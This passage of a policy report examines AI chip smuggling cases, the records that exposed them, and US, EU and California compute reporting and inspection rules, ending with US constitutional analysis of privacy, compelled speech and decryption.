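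Within days, Gigabyte traced the serial numbers to shipments it made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026). Gigabyte says the racks went to Malaysia under an export licence (EconoTimes, *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License*). These records place the rack in Malaysia and then in Shanghai about a year later, but they do not show who moved it. Shuoyao calls its ties to Megaspeed "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation" (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*).

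A regular audit could have found the rack missing within months if the Malaysian customer had been required to list its equipment by serial number and inspectors had checked the equipment in person. A report of the customer's total computing power would have been much less useful, since 72 chips could easily go unnoticed in a large company's total.

### Payments that did not match the shipments

In a smaller American case, prosecutors found a similar inconsistency in payment records. They charged two Chinese nationals in August 2025 with illegally exporting AI chips through a company called ALX Solutions. Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese Nationals Used US Firm to Illegally Export Chip Tech to China* (2025) reports that investigators found at least 20 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia that had never paid ALX. When one firm receives expensive chips and another pays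 for them, the recipient is probably not the real buyer.

The alleged exports lasted from October 2022 to July 2025. A chip registry that recorded both the buyer and the source of payment could have revealed the mismatch after the first few shipments. Periodic compute reports from cloud providers would not have helped, because ALX sold chips rather than renting them out.

In a comparable case, Singapore's authorities first charged three men with fraud-related offences in February 2025. The charges followed a US inquiry into whether the Chinese developer DeepSeek had bought restricted Nvidia chips through other countries. One defendant and his companies are contesting all the charges, according to Singapore Law Watch.

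### The cases nobody caught

All these cases came to light because someone made a mistake or someone else happened to look. Parks left his bills unpaid. The owner of the Shanghai rack borrowed against it and gave the bank its serial number, which a buyer with enough cash would not have had to do. AI companies choose which abuses to publish, and can publish only those they noticed. The number of known cases is therefore a very poor measure of how common misuse is. A rise might reflect more misuse, better detection or more journalists working on the subject.

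According to the US departments' statement, six investigations into semiconductor smuggling under the Trump administration have involved 17 defendants. These figures measure only what prosecutors have done, and the amount of smuggling could be many times larger.

National trade statistics avoid part of this problem because they cover all declared trade, not just the companies under suspicion. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Juniewicz considers the gap of about $3.2 billion consistent with smuggling on that scale. The gap could also have other causes. Importing countries often record where goods were made and exporting countries where they are going next, so a server that travels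 from Malaysia to China through Hong Kong may appear in one set of figures and not the other. The statistics also can't identify individual smugglers.

Regular audits of randomly chosen companies would give a better estimate of how common violations are than any number of scandals could, provided the auditors could recognise violations. If they examined 100 providers and found discrepancies at five, officials could reasonably infer that the true share was around 2 to 11 per cent.

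### What a periodic compute report would contain

The table compares the main cases by the records that exposed the misuse. "Compute report" here means a provider's periodic statement of its customers' identities, the amount of computing power each customer used, and the provider's own stock of chips.

| Case | Record that exposed it | Who found it | Time before discovery | In a compute report? |
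|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying of Claude | Shared payments, network addresses, timing of requests | Anthropic | Unknown; one campaign still under way | No |
| Parks's cryptocurrency mining | Unpaid bills and unusual use | Cloud providers | Up to eight months | Usage and identity, but not unpaid bills |
| Mining on hijacked accounts in Ukraine | Signs that accounts were compromised | A cloud provider | About two years | Only the usage, under the victims' names |
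| Megaspeed's missing chips | Imports that exceeded known installations | Commerce opened the case; Bloomberg published the mismatch | One to two years | Yes, but only one side of the comparison |
| Rack in Shanghai | Serial number in a loan filing | Bloomberg | About a year | Only if it listed serial numbers |
| ALX Solutions | Shipments without matching payments | US investigators | Nearly three years | No |

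Most compute rules depend on volume of use, but that figure was not decisive by itself in any of these cases. It mattered in the Megaspeed case because reporters could compare it with imports. Even accurate software for recognising training would not have helped much, since most of the culprits were hiding who they were or where the chips had gone.

The most useful part of a report would be identity in a case like Parks's, and the chip inventory in the case of a company under the same suspicion as Megaspeed. The companies would keep the data on payments, network addresses and the timing of requests, which they need within minutes or days.

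Adding serial numbers to the report would take providers little extra work, because they already track their equipment for repairs and warranties. It would also make false reports riskier, because an inspector could ask to see a particular machine.

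## Reporting and inspection rules that governments have written

Neither the United States nor the European Union requires cloud companies to report regularly who uses their AI chips. The US Commerce Department came closest in 2024, when it proposed quarterly reports on the largest training runs and clusters, and identity checks on foreign cloud customers. It adopted neither proposal. The rules in force are narrower. The American ones apply to companies that sell, buy or host exported chips, and the European ones apply to developers of very large models.

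| Rule | Who has duties | Threshold | When | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US survey of AI developers (January 2024) | Companies that Commerce selected | None stated | Once | Carried out |
| US checks on foreign cloud customers (January 2024) | US cloud companies and their resellers | Identity: any foreign account. Training reports: left for later | When an account opens, and at each large training deal | Proposed, never adopted |
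| US quarterly reports (September 2024) | Developers and cluster owners | 10^26 operations, or 10^20 per second | Every three months | Proposed, never adopted |
| US approval of data centres abroad (October 2024) | Data centres that apply | None | On application, then regularly | Adopted, voluntary |
| US chip sales to China (January 2026) | Exporters and Chinese buyers | Chips up to about the H200's level | With each licence application | In force |
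| US remote-access rule (November 2026) | Data centres with Chinese customers | About 760 H100s | Before a licence is needed | In force |
| EU AI Act | Model developers | 10^25 operations | Within two weeks | In force |
| California's SB 27 (December 2026) | Developers spending over $1 billion a year on frontier research | One model above 10^25 operations | Monthly | Introduced, not yet debated |

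### The January 2024 survey

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies that were developing powerful AI models or owned very large computing clusters. Commerce gave the task to its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls. On 26 January 2024, the bureau sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing powerful models or planning to.

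The survey shows how quickly a government can demand this information when a law already allows it. But Commerce chose the recipients, so it would have missed any developer it did not know about. The answers also covered only one point in time, in an industry that was doubling its compute every few months. They were confidential, so outsiders can't judge how complete they were or what the government learned.

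### Quarterly reports on training runs and clusters

In September 2024 the bureau proposed making the survey a continuing duty. Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would have required reports from those who carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or who acquired or built a cluster that could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations per second and whose machines were linked by connections faster than 300 gigabits per second.

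The duty would have applied to American citizens and permanent residents, to organisations set up under US law, including their foreign branches, and to anyone located in the United States. It would also have covered universities and research centres. A US company renting chips abroad would still have been covered, although a subsidiary incorporated in another country apparently would not.

Reaching 10^20 operations per second takes about 101,000 H100s on 16-bit numbers but only half as many on 8-bit numbers, and the proposal did not specify a number format. A company with 70,000 H100s could therefore have argued that it was below the threshold while Commerce argued that it was above. The proposal did specify that when a chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third in a single step, as AI chips usually do, the step counts as two operations.

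The two thresholds correspond to very different amounts of hardware. A developer can finish a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days on about 32,500 H100s, less than a third of the number in a reportable cluster. The developer would have had to report the run, but the cloud company that owned the chips would not have had to report anything. Commerce would have had no figure from the provider to compare with the developer's account.

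A company could also have owned several clusters of this size without reporting any of them, if only slower connections ran between them. But the proposal dropped the executive order's condition that all the machines be in one data centre, so several sites joined by fast links could have counted as one reportable cluster. The text did not define "possession" of a cluster, so it was unclear whether a developer such as OpenAI, which rents nearly all its chips, would have had to report a rented cluster or could have left this to the owner.

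The reporting dates were 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January. On each date, a company would have listed its reportable activities from the previous quarter and those it planned for the six months after that date.

The notification could have been a short email. Commerce would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. The company would have had 14 days to complete any incomplete answers. It would have had seven days to explain unclear ones, and could have asked for more time.

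The six-month look-ahead matters because a typical frontier run takes about 100 days. Suppose a developer decides in February to start a run on 1 June. It declares the plan on 15 April, and if Commerce sends its questions a week later, the answers arrive by 22 May, before training starts. But suppose another developer decides on 1 May to start a run on 15 May. Its next reporting date is 15 July, and if Commerce again takes a week to send questions, the answers may not arrive until 21 August, two days before the run would finish. The second case would probably be uncommon because plans for a cluster of this size usually take longer to make, but a developer that already had the chips could change its plans at short notice.

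A company that stopped doing anything reportable would still have had to confirm to Commerce, on each of the next seven quarterly reporting dates, that it had nothing to report. If its last notification was in April 2025, its final confirmation would have been due in January 2027. Each confirmation would have taken an honest company a few minutes, but a company that had secretly resumed training would have had to make a false statement to the government every three months. However, a developer that had always stayed below both thresholds would never have had to report, and the text contained no rule for adding together separate runs or the work of related companies.

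### What Commerce would have asked, and what it would have checked

The questions were to cover four subjects:

- planned and current training, and how the company protected it from physical and online attacks
- who owned and held the model's weights (its internal numbers), and how the company protected them
- the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do dangerous things
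- anything else about the model's safety or reliability, or about risks to national security

The proposal's list mostly covers information about models. The executive order had also told Commerce to find out where the large clusters were and how much computing power each had, but the list includes neither. Commerce could still have asked about both, because the list was a minimum. It could also have asked who used a cluster and for what purposes, though nothing in the text required it to.

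The proposal did not provide for audits. Commerce would have checked whether responses were complete and followed up on unclear ones, but it did not propose to compare the answers with bills, chip purchases or measurements. If a company had reported a run of 2 × 10^26 operations as 1.1 × 10^26, nothing in the procedure would have revealed the error.

Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that new respondents would together spend 5,000 hours a year on the survey. If there were 15, each would have spent about 333 hours, or roughly two months of one employee's time. With so few companies, a small team of auditors could have examined every report. The survey would cover more companies today, since the largest known training run is now about five times the threshold.

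The department asked the public how often companies should report and how it should store the companies' answers, which it called extremely sensitive and planned to treat as confidential. A separate survey would have covered models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, for which the executive order had set a much lower threshold of 10^23 operations.

### A defence law as the basis for AI reports

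The Commerce Department relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make sure American industry can supply what national defence needs. The government regularly uses the act to survey industries such as shipbuilding and electronics. To apply it to AI, Commerce had to explain why the armed forces needed to know about private companies' training runs.

The government argued that military equipment already contained AI, for example in aircraft, in devices that intercept signals and in software that detects cyberattacks, and that the most powerful models could improve all of these. It therefore needed to know how many companies could build such models and whether to encourage more. It also needed to know whether the models were reliable enough for military use and safe from sabotage. Finally, it wanted to see the results of tests for dangerous abilities because it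 had to prepare for enemies who might use similar models to develop weapons.

This reasoning fits some questions better than others. The number of companies able to train a frontier model is a fact about industrial capacity, like the number of shipyards. Whether a commercial chatbot can evade human control has less to do with the Act's original purpose, and critics of the order disputed that the Act covered such questions.

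The Act gives the government much more power than the proposal used. Officials may demand reports, require companies to keep particular records, inspect their books and premises, and take testimony under oath. A compute audit would need these powers. Commerce could have required developers to keep their usage logs and then sent inspectors to compare the logs with the reports. Someone who deliberately refuses to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is too small to matter to a company that spends billions on chips, but the threat of prison might influence the executives who sign its reports.

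The Act also bars the government from publishing what a company tells it, unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence. Companies may report more honestly if they know rivals won't see their answers. But researchers and the public would have learned little unless Commerce had published industry-wide totals.

### Identity checks on foreign cloud customers

Quarterly reports would have covered American developers. Commerce had published a separate proposal in January 2024 to cover foreign developers who rent American computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) describes two duties for US cloud companies.

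The first duty was to check the identity of every foreign customer. Commerce was mainly worried about hackers, who could rent American servers for an attack and move to new ones before investigators identified them. Foreign resellers made this worse, because they might not record who their customers were and American investigators could not easily force them to answer. Cloud companies would therefore have had to make sure their foreign resellers checked identities too.

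The proposal had no compute threshold for these checks. Someone abroad who rented one small server would have had to prove who they were, whereas Egan and Heim's scheme would have checked only customers near the frontier. A cloud company would also have needed to tell which customers were foreign, so in practice it would have had to ask American customers for information too. Companies told Commerce that they had no common practice for this. Most collected only an email address and a payment method before opening an account, which is too little to reveal a company's owners.

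The second duty would have required a cloud company to report to Commerce whenever it knew that a deal could allow a foreign customer to train a large AI model with abilities useful for cyberattacks. The report would have had to at least identify the customer and disclose the training run. Foreign resellers would have had to send the same information to the cloud company, which would have passed it to Commerce. A reseller that refused could no longer have sold the service.

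Commerce put off setting the threshold for these reports so that it could adjust it as the technology developed. Until it set one, nobody could say how many deals would be reportable. The duty to report also depended on what the company knew. Since cloud companies avoid looking at customers' code and data, a customer could have rented a large cluster for "research" without saying what it was running. The signs described earlier, such as the number of chips and the speed of their connections, would often have been enough to raise suspicion, but a company that preferred not to know had little reason to look for them.

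Cloud companies could have applied for an exemption from the identity checks if they had a good enough programme for preventing abuse. To deal with customers it considered dangerous, Commerce could also have prohibited or restricted accounts from a particular country or for a particular person, but it would have had to investigate first and show reasonable grounds.

Commerce had consulted companies on the identity checks in 2021, before the AI reports existed. Some warned that skilled hackers would get past the checks and that honest foreign customers might move to cloud companies based elsewhere. The first objection is less serious for frontier training than for hacking. A hacker needs one cheap account for a few days, while a developer needs thousands of chips for months, which gives the provider time and reason to check the developer's identity documents carefully. Whether customers would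 leave depends on whether other countries introduce similar checks and whether foreign providers have enough chips to serve them.

### What the 2025 repeal removed

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, which removed the instruction behind the quarterly reports. Commerce had not yet adopted the rule and never did, so companies never had a duty under it.

The Defense Production Act did not change, and neither did a 2012 order that gave Commerce the power to run industry surveys. A later administration could therefore send out another survey like the January 2024 one without waiting for Congress. It might have to defend its reasons in court, but it could reuse the form and deadlines.

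The repeal of Biden's order removed the basis for the cloud proposal's reports on foreign AI training and its duties concerning foreign resellers. The proposal's identity checks came from a different order, which Trump had signed on 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended. That order remained in force, so Commerce could still have required cloud companies to identify foreign customers directly, but it did not.

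Both proposals show how easily a reporting system can end when it depends on an executive order. The United States collected one set of answers in early 2024, too little to show a trend, and stopped just as the number of very large training runs began to grow.

### Approved data centres and chip sales to China

Export controls give the US government a stronger position, because a company that wants American chips needs the government's permission. The Commerce Department can make information a condition of the sale and refuse the next shipment if the information turns out to be false, without having to send inspectors to every cloud company in the world.

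In October 2024 the Commerce Department used this position to get information from data centres abroad. A data centre in a country where AI chips normally need an export licence can apply to become a "validated end user", which lets it receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. In return it has to tell the US government about its customers, security and business ties, report regularly on the chips it receives, and accept on-site reviews by American officials. Of all the rules governments have adopted, this one comes closest to a compute audit, because it combines a customer list, a chip count and a site visit. But it covers only data centres that ask for approval, and a company with something to hide can keep applying for ordinary licences or buy through intermediaries.

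In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have extended such conditions to much of the world and limited how many chips most countries could buy. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it.

In January 2026, the US Commerce Department changed its rule on selling chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. It had normally refused licences for these sales, but now considers them case by case if the exporter can show that the sale meets several conditions. The Chinese buyer must have strict procedures for checking its own customers, so that nobody barred from using the chips can access them over the internet. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips to confirm that they are no more powerful than the exporter says.

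The laboratory test is an outside check, but it takes place before export. After that, Commerce relies on what the buyer tells the exporter, because American officials can inspect a company in China only if the Chinese government cooperates. A Chinese cloud company could have an excellent written procedure and ignore it. The licence application would not reveal this to Commerce, though a leak or a court case might.

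### The remote-access rule and its threshold

These rules still left Chinese companies free to rent restricted chips in other countries, as Megaspeed's customers may have done. Commerce closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026), advanced AI chips now need a licence if they are for a data centre that supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies. The interim final rule already binds companies while Commerce considers comments and possible changes.

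The rule sets the line at 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, the measure that US export controls use for AI chips. For one chip, the calculation is:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each number

An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 15,800. A total score of 12,000,000 therefore equals about 760 chips. The H100's score is the same for 8-bit numbers, because it processes them twice as fast but each has half as many bits. The measure therefore avoids the dispute over number formats that the September 2024 proposal would have made likely.

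A cluster of 760 H100s is small by frontier standards and draws about one megawatt. At 40 per cent utilisation, it would need a little over ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The September 2024 proposal would have required reports only from clusters at least about 130 times as large. Commerce can set a much lower threshold here because it applies only to business with Chinese companies. If it applied to all customers, it would cover many ordinary businesses and universities.

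The threshold measures capacity, so a data centre can apply it before anyone starts using the chips, without estimating utilisation or guessing whether a customer is training a model or running one. An auditor could check the figure using the rental contracts and network records.

Customers' identity is much harder to establish. To determine whether it needs a licence, a data centre operator has to identify which of its customers are Chinese companies and keep a running total of the capacity it supplies to them. Since a Chinese company can rent through a foreign subsidiary or a reseller, the operator also has to find out who owns each customer and who is using the chips. Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that cloud companies collect similar information, but here the duty arises from the need for a licence, and the operator keeps most of the information itself.

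Splitting rentals is a weakness here too, because a Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten data centres with different owners. Slow connections between the sites would make it harder to train one large model on all 7,000 chips, but the developer could still run a finished model for its customers.

### Notification under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts its duties on the developer of a model, wherever the chips are. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", meaning that its failures or misuse could cause very large-scale harm. The developer must notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or the developer learning that it will. A notification can therefore be due before training has finished. The Act was drafted on the expectation that many companies would know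 in advance, because they reserve chips well before a large run.

According to the Act's introduction, the total includes computing used for the main training run, later adjustments to the model and the production of artificial training data. A developer therefore can't stay below the threshold by describing one long project as several shorter ones. The proposed American rule would have counted each training run, with no similar instruction to add them up.

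Guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025 accept two ways of estimating the total. A developer can calculate it from the chips it used, as in compute accounting, or from the size of the model and of its training data:

operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

The factor of 6 comes from the two operations per parameter in the forward pass and the four in the backward pass. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold. The guidelines ask for an estimate accurate to within 30 per cent, so a developer whose good-faith estimate is 0.9 × 10^25 might have exceeded the threshold.

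An auditor could use both formulas on the same model. If the chips could have performed 5 × 10^25 operations and the model's size accounts for only 1.2 × 10^25, the developer would have to say what the rest was for. Much of it might have gone to experiments and failed runs, or to a second, undeclared model. The Act does not require anyone to make this comparison, but it does require developers to keep records of the compute and training time, which an official would need for it.

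The Commission's AI Office supervises these duties. It can demand documents and test a model itself, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A false notification can therefore bring a far larger fine than under the American defence law. But the AI Office learns about a model's compute from the company that trained it. The Act does not make cloud companies report their customers' use, and a developer notifies once for each model, not at set intervals. The Office would therefore find it hard to discover an unreported model that a company uses only internally.

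### California's proposal for monthly reports

California first considered compute rules in 2024, in a bill called SB 1047. It would have required anyone operating a large computing cluster to have written procedures for identifying customers who rented enough computing power to train a very large model, and for assessing whether they intended to train one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Its successor, SB 53, became law in 2025 without the duties for cluster operators. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes SB 53 as "much narrower". AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that California, New York and Illinois have all passed frontier AI laws that deal with transparency, safety plans and incident reporting.

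A new California bill, SB 27, would go much further. State Senator Josh Becker introduced it, as the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, when the new legislative session opened on 7 December 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is one of its sponsors. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which goes through the text of the bill, also gives 7 December as the date of introduction, but a video page on the state senate's website, *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers* (Office of Senator Josh Becker), is dated 4 December.

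The bill would require the largest developers to publish a monthly report on their most advanced models and on how they divide their compute. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* lists three categories: reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. No other rule or bill described here would make companies report their compute allocation regularly. Becker said the bill would apply to five companies, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), but he did not name them.

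These figures would matter because the bill would also limit the share of compute that a company may spend on frontier research. It would require a company to wait a set period before using a new model to speed up its own research. The percentage and the waiting period are still blank in the bill. From July 2027, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services could impose other limits on the pace of development or set a minimum share of compute for safety work. The office would first have to explain its findings and consider less burdensome options.

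The most detailed analysis, *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), comes from supporters who hope the bill will slow AI development and who advised one of the groups sponsoring it. They say the bill covers developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. Despite their support, they find serious weaknesses in how it would measure and check compute.

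Both White, in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, and Focal News report that independent evaluators would verify the monthly figures. Lifland and colleagues point out that verification becomes compulsory only on 1 October 2028, while the limit on research compute would start on 1 April 2027. For 18 months, companies could report that they were obeying the limit without anyone having to check, and the state would have no power to audit them itself. Bonta could still sue a company he believed was lying, but he would need evidence from another source, such as a whistleblower.

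Another problem is that the bill measures computing use in operations and lets each developer decide how to count them. Suppose a company uses half of its identical chips for research and half to serve customers. Research runs at 40 per cent of the chips' peak speed, but serving customers runs at only 10 per cent, because chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Research makes up 80 per cent of the total if the company counts the operations its chips performed, but 50 per cent if it assumes that all its chips ran at the same speed. If the law limited research to 60 per cent, the company would break it only under the first method.

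Companies with several types of chip would have even more freedom, because they could also choose which chips to assign to research. The state could remove most of this freedom by requiring every company to use the same method. Counting chip-hours, weighted by each chip's peak speed, would be easier to verify from bills and schedules than counting actual operations. It would show less about how hard the chips had worked, but the state would not need that information to enforce a limit on shares.

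Lifland and colleagues are most worried about an exemption for models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. A developer could do its research with these smaller models, which better algorithms keep making more capable. The exemption could also take a company out of the law entirely, since only spending on larger models counts towards the $1 billion threshold. A company could also leave some of its research to start-ups that use its models but are not subject to the limit, and an evaluator who checked only the company's own clusters would find nothing wrong.

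The maximum fine for each violation would be $1 million a day or a percentage of the company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The bill leaves this percentage blank as well. Focal News reports that no one has settled what independent verification would cost. The evaluators would need access to the developers' internal job descriptions and schedules.

A companion bill, AB 1, might give them some of this access. Mowshowitz describes it as a stricter version of SB 53 that places "embedded evaluators" at the companies. An evaluator who works inside a developer for months is more likely than an accountant who visits once a year to notice that a team has labelled ordinary research as safety work.

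The legislature begins its main work on 4 January 2027 and may change all of this. Congress could also intervene. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Nobody has formally introduced the draft.

### The proposals in Congress

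Three other federal proposals would create a regulator for frontier AI in the Commerce Department. None had become law by 4 December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) by Transformer, a publication on AI policy. All three would set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

The proposals differ in how the government would use its knowledge of a model. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how quickly models' abilities may grow. Most of its measures would start after 18 months. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

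These proposals focus on testing models rather than on regular compute reports, but the regulator would still need a way to learn which models exist. The MONITOR Act would require a company to seek approval before releasing a model, but the company could use the model internally for months before doing so. A quarterly report like the one Commerce proposed in 2024 would reveal the training run that produced the model. The evaluators in the SAFE AI draft could learn about the run from inside the company if it was large and well known enough for the government to have sent them there.

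## Legal analysis: privacy, free speech and trade secrets

The American proposals of 2024 never took effect, so no court had to decide whether they were constitutional. Lawyers instead have to reason from cases about banks, telephones and online services. The most detailed attempt is Lu's *Compute Monitoring* (2025), in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology. Lu concludes that the government can probably make cloud companies report how much computing their customers use, but would have a much weaker legal case for making them read customers' data, judge how dangerous a model is or build ways to bypass encryption.

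### When a provider searches for the government

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, but it restricts only the government. A cloud company that looks through a customer's files for its own reasons can tell the police what it finds. But if the company searches as the government's agent, the amendment applies to it too.

Appeals courts use different tests to decide who is a government agent. Some look mainly at whether the company meant to help the police or to serve its own interests, while others also ask whether the government compelled the search. Many of the cases concern images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online services to report such images when they find them, but does not require them to look. Several appeals courts have therefore held that companies that chose to scan customers' files were not government agents.

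The January 2024 proposal on foreign cloud customers would similarly have required providers to report training runs they knew about, but not to search for them. Lu thinks this would not have made them government agents. An order to examine training data would be legally riskier, since there is no public sign that the large providers do this for their own purposes. A duty to report only what a provider already knows is easier to defend in court, but it gives providers a reason not to find out more.

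Software that flags suspicious workloads raises a further problem, because courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open a file that a company's software has flagged but no employee has looked at. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and Washington State, where Google, Microsoft and Amazon have their headquarters, has ruled that they do. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits have ruled that they do not, partly because the software was so reliable at recognising known images. Software that labels a computing job as AI training is much less reliable, so officials would be wise to get a warrant before opening a customer's code in response to such a flag.

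### Usage figures and customers' own data

If a law makes providers hand over records they already hold, the demand clearly comes from the government. The customer then has to show that it could reasonably expect those records to stay private.

A reasonable expectation of privacy is difficult to establish for usage figures. In two cases from the 1970s, the Supreme Court held that people have no such expectation about the cheques they give a bank or the telephone numbers they dial, because they have voluntarily revealed these to a company. Courts have since applied this rule, known as the third-party doctrine, to internet addresses. Lu reasons that it also covers the amount of computing a customer buys and the logs of its use, which providers keep for ordinary business purposes.

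Amazon, Microsoft and Google all let customers encrypt the data and models they keep in the cloud with keys that the provider doesn't hold. Lu compares this to locking a briefcase, which courts have accepted as a reason to expect privacy. The law professor Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption is more like writing in a foreign language, which has never stopped the government from translating a text it lawfully holds. His critics reply that people can't guess a modern encryption key the way they can learn a language.

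This dispute has mattered less since the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), which came after Lu's article. Police investigating a robbery had obtained a suspect's phone locations from Google, and six of the nine justices held that this was a search. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion compares the location records to emails, documents and photographs, which "a user reasonably views as his own" even when Google stores them. On this reasoning, training data could be private whether or not the customer had encrypted it. But the case was about people's phones, and a court might give less protection to a company that rents 10,000 chips.

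*Chatrie* gives less help to a customer that wants to hide its usage figures. The majority refused to apply the third-party doctrine to phone location data because it reveals so much about a person's life and people don't really choose to share it. A chip-hour total reveals nothing so personal, and the provider has to calculate it to send a bill. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) finds that the old rulings on banks and telephones are still good law, though they apply to less and less. Some courts still read them broadly. Before *Chatrie*, according to Fallon, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that people generally can't expect privacy even in their Google searches.

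Lu's conclusion about usage figures is therefore probably still right, but less certain than it was in 2025. Justice Samuel Alito warned in his dissent that the majority's reasoning might eventually protect a person's Amazon purchases. If it did, customers could argue that it also protected their purchases of computing time. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, would ask whether the records are a person's own "papers" or "effects". That test would probably cover a customer's training data but not a provider's invoices.

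Providers could try to avoid the issue by writing consent to searches into their terms of service, but courts are divided on whether that works. One federal court held that a Microsoft customer had agreed to a search by accepting the company's terms, while an appeals court held that an internet provider's right to look at emails did not end its customers' expectation of privacy. Lu notes that the large cloud companies' terms leave customers in control of their data and include no notice of monitoring for the police, so they would be weak evidence of consent.

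### A provider's own right to refuse

Lu discusses searches from the customer's point of view. Providers also have Fourth Amendment rights, and a 2019 ruling on Airbnb suggests that these could be a bigger obstacle to regular reports than customers' rights.

To find illegal hotels, New York City ordered home-rental websites to report every short-term rental each month, with the host's name, address and fees. A federal judge suspended the ordinance before it took effect. According to Data Protection Report (2019), he relied on the companies' privacy rights rather than their users'. Goldman, in *Fourth Amendment Limits NYC’s Demands for Airbnb Customer Records*, quotes his reasoning that a company has good grounds to keep customer records private, because rivals could exploit them and customers might leave if it gave them away. The city had also told the websites to get their hosts' consent,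 but that did not resolve the problem because the right belonged to the websites.

The judge called the scale of the demand "breathtaking". In 2016 it would have covered more than 700,000 bookings on Airbnb alone, whether or not anyone suspected the hosts, and it had no end date. Another defect, Fortune (2019) reports, was that the companies had no neutral forum in which to contest a demand before each monthly deadline. EPIC's *Federal Court* (2019) explains that the judge followed *Los Angeles v. Patel*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let police inspect hotel registers on demand.

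A compute report could avoid most of these problems. If it covered only customers above a high threshold, a provider might have to report on only a few dozen. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld a comparable duty on banks to report cash transactions above $10,000. A regulator could also let providers take their objections to a judge before the deadline. The Airbnb decision was a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, so other courts don't have to follow it. But a regulator that demanded monthly reports on everyone who rents an AI chip would invite the same challenge.

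### Facts, judgements and decryption

The First Amendment prevents the government from forcing people and companies to speak, as well as from silencing them. Courts normally review compelled speech very strictly, but they are more lenient when a business has to disclose facts about its services. For this more lenient review to apply under *Zauderer*, a 1985 case, the information must be purely factual and uncontroversial. The duty to disclose it must also be justified and not too burdensome.

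Lu expects ordinary compute reports to pass this test. The customer's name, the number of chips and the dates of a training run are all facts, and providers already record most of them. National security is a strong enough reason to ask for them. A provider might object that customers can evade the rule by splitting their work, but Lu thinks a court would leave that question to the government.

The January 2024 proposal went further by covering models "with potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". A provider would therefore have to decide what a customer's model might be able to do and which uses count as malicious. Lu argues that this is a judgement rather than a fact, so a court might apply a stricter test. A regulator could avoid the problem by defining reportable runs by their number of operations and having its own experts assess the models.

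A recent case suggests that even factual disclosures may not get the lenient treatment Lu predicts. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block a California law that makes AI developers publish a summary of their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law. According to PPC Land, he treated the summary as commercial speech but applied "intermediate scrutiny", under which the government must show that a law directly serves an important interest. The law firm Jones Walker stresses that he ruled only that xAI was not entitled to emergency relief, not that the law was constitutional. xAI has appealed, and according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a ruling was expected before the end of 2026.

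Forcing a provider to decrypt customers' data would be much harder to defend. In 2016 the FBI got a court order for Apple to write software that would unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple objected, partly because it said this would violate its right to free speech. The FBI then paid someone else to break into the phone, so the courts never settled the question (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, 2024).

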